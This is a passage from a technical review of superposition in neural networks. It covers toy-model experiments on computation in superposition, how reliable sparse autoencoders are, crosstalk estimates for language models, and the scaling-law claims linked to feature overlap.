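where the matrix M contains the overlaps between the embedding vectors. A network can lower its loss by fitting the Mx part, without computing any extra ReLUs. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared, even in a network first trained with a nonzero M. The advantage was greatest when the overlaps had a size of about 0.03, the typical overlap of random vectors in 1,000 dimensions.

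This is strong evidence against the original interpretation, but as Shi and colleagues point out, the results come from single training runs. A hand-built network that uses M reproduced the general pattern but did not perform as well as the trained network.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. With the L⁴ loss, which uses the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well. Its loss was about 1/28 the loss of a network that computes 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the others.

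The change of loss matters because higher powers penalise large errors more. One error of size 1 and four errors of size ½ have the same total squared error, but their total fourth powers are 1 and ¼. Spreading errors over many inputs therefore gives a lower loss than concentrating them on a few. Every exponent tried from 2.5 to 8 led to this kind of solution.

In the trained network, each input activates a set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. When the researchers moved one input's activity onto another input's codeword, the second input's output was the highest in every tested pair. A simplified version with the same codewords and three adjustable numbers had a loss only 13% higher than the trained network's.

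The outputs are less accurate than they would be with one neuron per input. Each active output is about 81% of its correct value because the output weights are lower, which reduces crosstalk in the many inactive outputs.

This evidence supports computation in superposition for the modified task, but Bhagat and colleagues' criticism of the original experiment still applies. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers. The solution resembles the random sparse codes of Hänni and colleagues, but it computes ReLUs of separate inputs instead of ANDs and has no correction layers. A larger version with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons also spread its errors across all inputs, but the researchers did not check whether it used the same code.

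A network can compute more results than it has neurons without using superposition. In *computation in superposition two handcrafted models*, a trained network that memorised pairs of names used superposition in some neurons and a different method in others. A hand-built network based on the second method can memorise any number of pairs with two neurons. One way is to assign the numbers x and −x to the two names in each pair, with a different x for each pair. The neurons ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), where s is the sum of the two numbers, are then both zero only for a matching pair. This method relies on precise numbers instead of overlapping features.

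The loss used in training may also affect whether superposition appears in larger models. Language models don't usually train on L⁴ loss, and squared error did not produce superposition in the compressed-computation task. But Gibson's network, like language models, trained with a loss that measures the difference between probability distributions, and it also learned sparse codewords that share neurons.

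## What measurements of language models show

Predicting crosstalk in a language model with the random-sum formula requires the dimension d, the number of features m, the number k active at once, the overlaps between feature directions, and the strengths of the active features. The dimension is part of the model's design. Researchers must estimate the rest, and most of the estimates depend on settings they choose beforehand.

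| Quantity | Usual estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | Read from the model's design | Some companies keep it secret |
| Number of features | Size of a learned dictionary | The experimenter chooses the size |
| Number active | Average number of dictionary entries in use | The experimenter sets or tunes it |
| Overlaps | Dot products between learned directions | The directions may not be the true ones |
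| Strengths | Values of the active entries | They depend on the dictionary |

The assumption that few features are active at once also rests partly on intuition. Garg and colleagues justify it by observing that any piece of text seems to express only a small fraction of all possible concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

Most of these estimates come from sparse autoencoders, which have to learn the codebook and read the stored set at the same time. They are small networks that rewrite a model's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary:

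1. Record a layer's activation vectors on a large amount of text.
2. For each dictionary entry, take the dot product of the activation vector with a learned reading vector, add a bias and apply ReLU.
3. Multiply each result by the entry's learned direction and add everything up to reconstruct the activation vector.
4. Adjust all the vectors and biases to reduce the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the entries' values.

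The penalty pushes most values to zero. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest values. The dictionary entries, called latents, are candidates for features, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that the network itself uses them.

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Latents that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens were counted as "dead". They made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents, so the count depends heavily on the chosen dictionary size. Anthropic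 did not disclose the model's dimension, so the number of latents per dimension cannot be calculated.

A dictionary can contain too few latents or too many. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries, and they describe their own collection as incomplete. Barez and colleagues list duplicated features, split features, and dictionaries that change with the random seed among the known failures of sparse autoencoders.

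The number of active latents also depends on the settings. For layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used autoencoders with 50 or 100 active latents, while *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used between 80 and 320.

The wrong number of active latents also changes which features an autoencoder finds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that with too few, an autoencoder mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction. With too many, it finds other solutions that also mix features. Their proposed measure for finding the right number worked in toy models, and in language models it agreed with the number that gave the best results on a concept-detection test. By this measure, most commonly used autoencoders have too few active latents.

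### Overlaps and strengths

The number of features in a model is hard to estimate from how much they overlap. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find each feature's largest overlap with any other and average the results. The average is about 0.15 for their 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions, and they estimate that a billion features would be similarly crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. But this average grows very slowly with the number of features. For random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, it rises only from about 0.09 to 0.13 when the number of features goes from 16,384 to a billion. A small error in measuring the average would therefore change the estimated number of features by a large factor.

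Feature strengths are very unequal, at least in the dictionaries. Vompa found that strength falls much more steeply in the language model Qwen3-4B than in the image model CLIP. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines latents aligned with the single direction along which a model's activations vary most. These make up 0.7% to 3.9% of the live latents in nine language models. Removing them from a ranking of important latents reduced the average effect of the top 50 on the model's predictions by 87% in GPT-2 but only 16% in Gemma-2-9B. Averages over a dictionary can therefore depend heavily on a few unusual latents.

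### What the formula predicts

The table shows the expected errors for a model with 4,096 dimensions, such as Llama-3-8B, when the dot-product test checks every feature. We assume that the feature directions are random and that all active features have strength 1. The smaller dictionary is the one Korznikov and colleagues used for Llama-3-8B, with their lowest and highest numbers of active latents.

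| Features | Active | False positives, threshold ½ | False positives, best threshold | Misses, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 80 | 23 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 131,072 | 320 | 4,800 | 34 | 146 |
| 1 million | 100 | 700 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 million | 300 | 32,000 | 26 | 191 |

With a million features in 4,096 dimensions and 100 of them active, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096) = 0.156. A threshold of ½ is then 3.2 standard deviations above zero. An absent feature exceeds it with probability 0.0007, which gives about 700 false positives. Raising the threshold to 0.72 removes nearly all of them. With 300 active features, the standard deviation is 0.27, and even the best threshold misses almost two thirds of the active features.

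These figures leave out the part of the activation vector that the dictionary does not reconstruct. If 100 active features account for 65% of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over all directions, the remainder adds as much crosstalk as 54 more features. At a threshold of ½, this raises the expected number of false positives from 700 to about 4,900.

### Why a model might work anyway

Large language models work well. So if they have a million features with 300 active at a time, either at least one assumption behind the estimate of 32,000 false positives is wrong, or the errors matter less than they seem to.

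The number of false positives is proportional to the number of features, m, so a dictionary that splits every feature into ten latents overstates the false positives tenfold. Correcting for this would still leave about 3,200. The number of active features has a much larger effect. With 50 active instead of 300, a million features produce only about three false positives. Splitting and duplication are evidence that fewer features are active than the latents suggest, but the finding that most autoencoders have too few active latents is evidence for a higher number.

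**Learned geometry.** Spreading the directions more evenly can't reduce the average squared overlap much. With a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the lower limit is only 0.4% below the random value. Training can still affect which features overlap, and small networks give opposite directions to features that rarely occur together. But in language models, the directions that Borobia and colleagues examined had a worse worst case than random ones.

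**Helpful correlations.** Overlap between related features helped the small networks that Prieto and colleagues studied, but nobody has measured how much crosstalk this overlap offsets in a large model.

A model could read features nonlinearly, using later layers to subtract crosstalk as the stronger decoders do. The lasso can recover about 140 active features out of a million in 4,096 dimensions, according to the formula of Fletcher and colleagues, which is enough for the case of 100 active features but not 300. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out this kind of iterative decoding, but the proof doesn't show whether trained language models do so.

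**Tolerance of errors.** The next layer may not need a complete list of features. With 300 active features and a threshold of ½, each test is wrong only about 3% of the time. Models also tolerate some damage to their activations. When Vompa replaced Qwen3-4B's activation vectors with reconstructions from 32 active latents, the model's prediction loss rose by 2% to 7%, depending on the autoencoder. However, these reconstructions keep the strongest parts of the vector, so the experiment does not show how thousands of false features would affect the model.

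The explanations can also combine. A model with 150 active features, partly correlated and unequal in strength, might rely only modestly on nonlinear reading. Without a reliable value for k, the measurements can't determine how much each explanation contributes.

### Does crosstalk explain why wider models do better?

Language models improve predictably as they grow, and Liu, Liu and Gore argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that this is partly because crosstalk decreases. They trained a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy network on up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency, and varied the dimension from 8 to 1,024. They used weight decay to control how many features the network represented. Ordinary weight decay made it drop most of them, while a reversed version, which pushes every direction towards length 1, made it keep them all.

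When the network represented only about d features, its loss was roughly proportional to the total frequency of the features it dropped. The effect of extra dimensions then depended on how common the next features were. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/d^(α−1).

When the network represented all the features, its loss came mainly from overlaps between their vectors. The average squared overlap is about 1/d in d dimensions, so doubling the dimension should halve the loss. Liu and colleagues fitted the exponent for three frequency distributions and got 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, all close to the predicted 1. The loss also grew in proportion to the average number of active features, as crosstalk variance does in a random sum.

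The rule fails when frequencies fall very steeply. At most about d²/2 directions can all have the minimum overlap with one another, so the network gives the most common features small overlaps and the rest larger ones. For α above 1.5, the fitted exponent was close to 2(α − 1). *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) adds that a network in this toy model can still fail to represent some features. The number it represents rises with the dimension until a transition, after which it represents all of them.

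To test real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the final matrix, which turns activation vectors into token scores. They examined the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/d, although the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. Token frequencies had an α close to 1, in the range where the toy model predicts that loss falls as 1/d. They then fitted the models' losses on four datasets with

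loss = C/d^a + a constant,

using one C and one exponent a for all models, and a separate constant for each combination of model family and dataset. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04.

This is close to 1, but the evidence that crosstalk causes the loss is weak:

- Even random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/d. The measured overlaps therefore show only that the token directions are well spread out, which would be true whether or not they limit the model's accuracy.
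- Tokens outnumber dimensions by design. Their directions say little about how many features the model represents in its middle layers.
- Wider models are also deeper and have more parameters. Liu and colleagues suggest that the losses due to width and depth fall at a similar rate, but their fit can't separate the two.
- The fit has 18 parameters, and the exponent's distance from 1 is more than twice its stated uncertainty.

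Liu and colleagues say they have not solved the toy model mathematically and don't know why language models would represent every token without the reversed weight decay. Shi and colleagues conclude that the matching exponents are a reason to test the mechanism directly, by checking whether crosstalk predicts how loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

### An autoencoder with iterative decoding

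An ordinary sparse autoencoder computes all its latents in one step, much like the dot-product test, so it may miss features that a stronger decoder could find. Vompa therefore built an autoencoder based on iterative hard thresholding. It starts with a TopK estimate and corrects it over several rounds, using a learned step size for each round.

On artificial data with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, this refinement recovered active features beyond the limit of a single linear step. Vompa then compared it with a one-step autoencoder and one based on matching pursuit. All three kept at most 32 latents per input and had dictionaries four times as large as the model's dimension. The table shows the average increase in loss over three training runs when their reconstructions replaced the original activations.

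| Method | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| Iterative, 4 rounds | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| Iterative, 16 rounds | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 rounds | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Iterative decoding halved the added loss in CLIP. In the language model, four rounds made almost no difference and 16 rounds made the result worse. Matching pursuit did best in the language model, which Vompa attributes to the very unequal strengths. Every method explained about 99.9% of the variance in Qwen3-4B, so explained variance could not be used to distinguish between them.

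As in *SynthSAEBench*, better reconstruction does not show that the latents are real features. Vompa also says the connection between the theory of linear reading and how language models work is speculative.

### Nearly random directions that score well

If sparse autoencoders recover a model's real codebook, they should clearly outperform autoencoders with random directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with two baselines: one kept the directions fixed at their random starting values, and the other let each direction change only if its cosine with its starting direction stayed at or above 0.8.

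The autoencoders with restricted directions explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained ones. They also came close on three standard tests:

- When a language model described a latent in words and tried to predict from the description which texts would activate it, the scores were 0.87 and 0.90.
- When a single latent had to identify a concept such as a text's sentiment, they were 0.69 and 0.72.
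- When researchers edited one fact through the latents, for example moving Paris to Japan while its people still spoke French, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

High scores on these tests therefore can't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* finds that some benchmark scores get worse as an autoencoder trains.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. The data had 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, and an average of 20 were active at once. When some features were more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while another type found only three features.

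There are good replies to both experiments. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, which leaves considerable room for learning. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only 0.02 with that feature. Completely fixed directions did clearly worse than trained ones, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on editing. They matched trained ones at identifying concepts in one setting, but the autoencoder could still learn how to read them.

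The artificial data also had more crosstalk. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, its standard deviation is about 0.45, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the settings used with Llama-3-8B. TopK's near-perfect result shows that recovery can work under favourable conditions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

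### Whether large models have more features than dimensions

Some features may not be single directions. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months as circles in two-dimensional subspaces. Replacing the contents of these subspaces changed the models' answers to questions about dates. A sparse autoencoder can only approximate a curve, using many separate directions, and counting each direction as a feature would overestimate m.

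Vompa replies that a linear test can still separate each day from the others, even if the days together form a circle. Shi and colleagues add that correlated one-dimensional features can also produce a circle when a layer compresses them. The data so far fit either view.

The main claim of the superposition hypothesis, that models have more features than neurons, also lacks a direct test in large models. In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues looked for more than 100 properties in the neurons of Pythia models. In early layers, they found neurons that responded to a compound word and to unrelated phrases. Adding the outputs of three such neurons identified one compound word almost perfectly. We would expect this if the codes overlap, but as Shi and colleagues point out, the study did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still classed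 superposition as a hypothesis.

The strongest argument that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions is the size of the dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet's had almost 12 million live latents, whereas language models usually have thousands or tens of thousands of dimensions. Even if 99% of the latents were duplicates or fragments, about 120,000 would remain. Templeton and colleagues also showed that changing selected latents alters the model's behaviour in ways that fit their descriptions, which is hard to explain if the latents are arbitrary. But they tested only a small selection. To confirm the hypothesis for a layer, researchers would have to identify more distinct features than the layer has dimensions and show that a single decoder recovers all of them accurately.
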